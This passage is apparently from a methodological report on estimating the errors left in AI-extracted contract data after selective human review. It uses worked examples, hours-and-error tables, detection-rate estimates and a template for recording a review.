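The company won't know the number of false claims or the starting share of reliable reports, so these inputs are the hardest to justify. It can use its estimate of the table's error rate instead. If 1% of values are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a report is reliable after clean checks depends only on how many values remain unchecked. For the board report, five clean checks leave 75 values unchecked, which raises the chance from 45% to 47% (0.99^75). Reaching 80% takes 58 clean checks, a little under two hours, so the company may as well check all 80 values.

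### The errors left in the contracts

In the stratified example, the table had 1,600 wrong values. Of these, 1,000 were among the 10,000 values from poor scans, and 600 were among the 60,000 from clean files. The number that remain after review is

1,600 × (1 − d × R),

where d is the detection rate and R is the share of all the wrong values that lie in the part people check. The table uses a detection rate of 80%, two minutes per check and no false corrections.

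| What people check | Hours | Wrong values left | Share of the 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,600 | 2.3% |
| A random sample of 306 | 10 | about 1,594 | 2.3% |
| All 10,000 values from poor scans | 333 | 800 | 1.1% |
| Everything | 2,333 | 320 | 0.5% |

The random sample removes almost no errors, but it is the only one of the first three approaches from which the company can learn anything about the whole table. Checking the scans halves the number of errors in a seventh of the time a full check would take. Of the 800 errors that remain, 600 are in the clean files, which nobody has checked, and 200 are in the scans, where reviewers missed them.

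Two other papers have formulas for selective review that cover only part of this total. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed items as p(1 − R)/(1 − b), where p is the overall error rate, R is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed items, and b is the share of items that people review. For the contracts, this is 2.3% × 0.375/0.857, or 1.0%, which matches the error rate in the clean files. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for collecting data on how batteries age, multiplies the error rate among the items its software accepts automatically by their share of the total. That gives 0.86% for the contracts, or 600 errors. The paper explicitly assumes that reviewers are always right, so this figure leaves out the 200 errors they missed.

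Reviewers remove an error about every 25 minutes in the scans and every 250 minutes in the clean files. Checking the clean files is therefore worthwhile for the critical fields, where an undetected error wastes 600 minutes, but not for the minor ones, where it wastes 50.

Even a full check of the critical fields may not bring their error rate below the limit of 0.3%. If their 15,000 values are spread evenly over the scans and the clean files, about 343 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors leave about 69, or 0.46%. A second independent review would take another 500 hours. If it caught only half of the remaining errors, it would leave about 34, or 0.23%, which is within the limit.

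This work doesn't check the blanks, where about 600 facts were missed. After the scans, the table therefore has about 1,400 faults, of which 800 are wrong values and 600 are missing ones. The next 33 hours would be best spent checking the values that a second model finds in the blanks, a step that recovered 400 missed facts in the earlier example.

How well this kind of plan works depends on how precisely the company can locate the errors. Oni and colleagues simulated such a plan on groups of 100 of the cancer patients. A history counted as wrong if it contained any mistake, and review continued until unreviewed patients with a wrong history made up only 5% of the group. Before each round, the model received the clinicians' earlier decisions as examples.

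| How the next patients were chosen | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' decisions on similar changes | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which histories were wrong | 29.8% |

The third method groups similar drug changes and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model in each group. If a group has few decisions, it instead uses how consistently clinicians have treated that pattern. The method doesn't need a reliable confidence score, and the company could do the same by counting corrections for each field and contract type. It also gives a running estimate of the remaining errors, which is accurate only if the unreviewed cases in each group resemble the reviewed ones. Reviewing a small random sample of the unreviewed cases would test this.

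The simulation assumed that clinicians' reviews were always right. The results imply that about a third of the histories were wrong at the start. If clinicians had missed one wrong history in five, about 7% of all histories would have stayed wrong even if they had reviewed every patient, so no method of choosing patients could have reduced the error rate to 5%.

### Estimating the remainder from the company's own results

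In practice the company doesn't know that there were 1,600 errors. It has to estimate the number remaining based on the errors its reviewers found, with a separate calculation for each part of the table.

In the part they checked in full, reviewers found 800 wrong values in the scans. If they catch a share d of errors, they missed about 800 × (1 − d)/d. They caught 40 of 50 planted errors, so d is about 80% and they missed about 200. The 95% interval for d is 67% to 89%, which puts the number missed between about 100 and 390.

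The company needs a random sample from the part that people didn't check. Suppose reviewers check 600 values from the clean files, which takes 20 hours, and find five wrong. That is 0.83%, or 1.04% after dividing by 0.8, which suggests about 625 wrong values among the 60,000.

The estimate for the whole table is therefore about 825 wrong values, close to the true 800, but the uncertainty is much larger than that difference. If reviewers catch only 67% of errors and the error rate in the clean files is at its 95% upper limit of 1.7%, nearly 2,000 wrong values remain, or 2.8%. The company can say with confidence that it removed 800 errors, because it counted them. It would need a larger sample from the clean files or more planted errors to say that fewer than 2% of the values are still wrong.

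### What the record of the check should state

A useful record of the review lets an outsider work out which values people checked, how well they checked them and what they probably missed. "Reviewed by a human" is too vague for this, because it could describe any row of the hours table. A record for the invented contracts might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | 70,000 values and 30,000 blanks from 5,000 contracts, 20 fields; list of any files nobody could read |
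| System | Model and version, prompt, field descriptions, scanning software, date of extraction |
| Rules set before the check | What counts as wrong in each field; limits of 0.3% for critical and 5% for minor fields |
| Selection | All 10,000 values from poor scans; 600 random values from clean files, with the method of drawing them |
| Reviewers | Who they were, what the screen showed them, and whether they saw the AI system's value first |
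| Errors found | 800 in the scans, 5 in the random sample, all corrected |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 planted errors caught |
| Wrong values left | About 825, possibly nearly 2,000 |
| Missed facts | About 600, possibly 220 to 1,300, from a search of 300 blanks |
| Earlier attempts | Each failed sample, its result, and what the company changed afterwards |
| Decision | Accepted for listing contracts to read; not accepted for sending notices automatically, because the critical fields still exceed their limit |
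| Valid until | Any change of model, prompt, software or document type |

People most often leave out the earlier attempts, which a reader needs to interpret everything else. A pass on the first attempt is stronger evidence than the same pass after four failures. *MIL-STD-1916* likewise requires contractors to keep records of corrective action for critical defects and show them to the government's representative.

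The decision should name a use, since the error rate a company can tolerate depends on what it does with the data.
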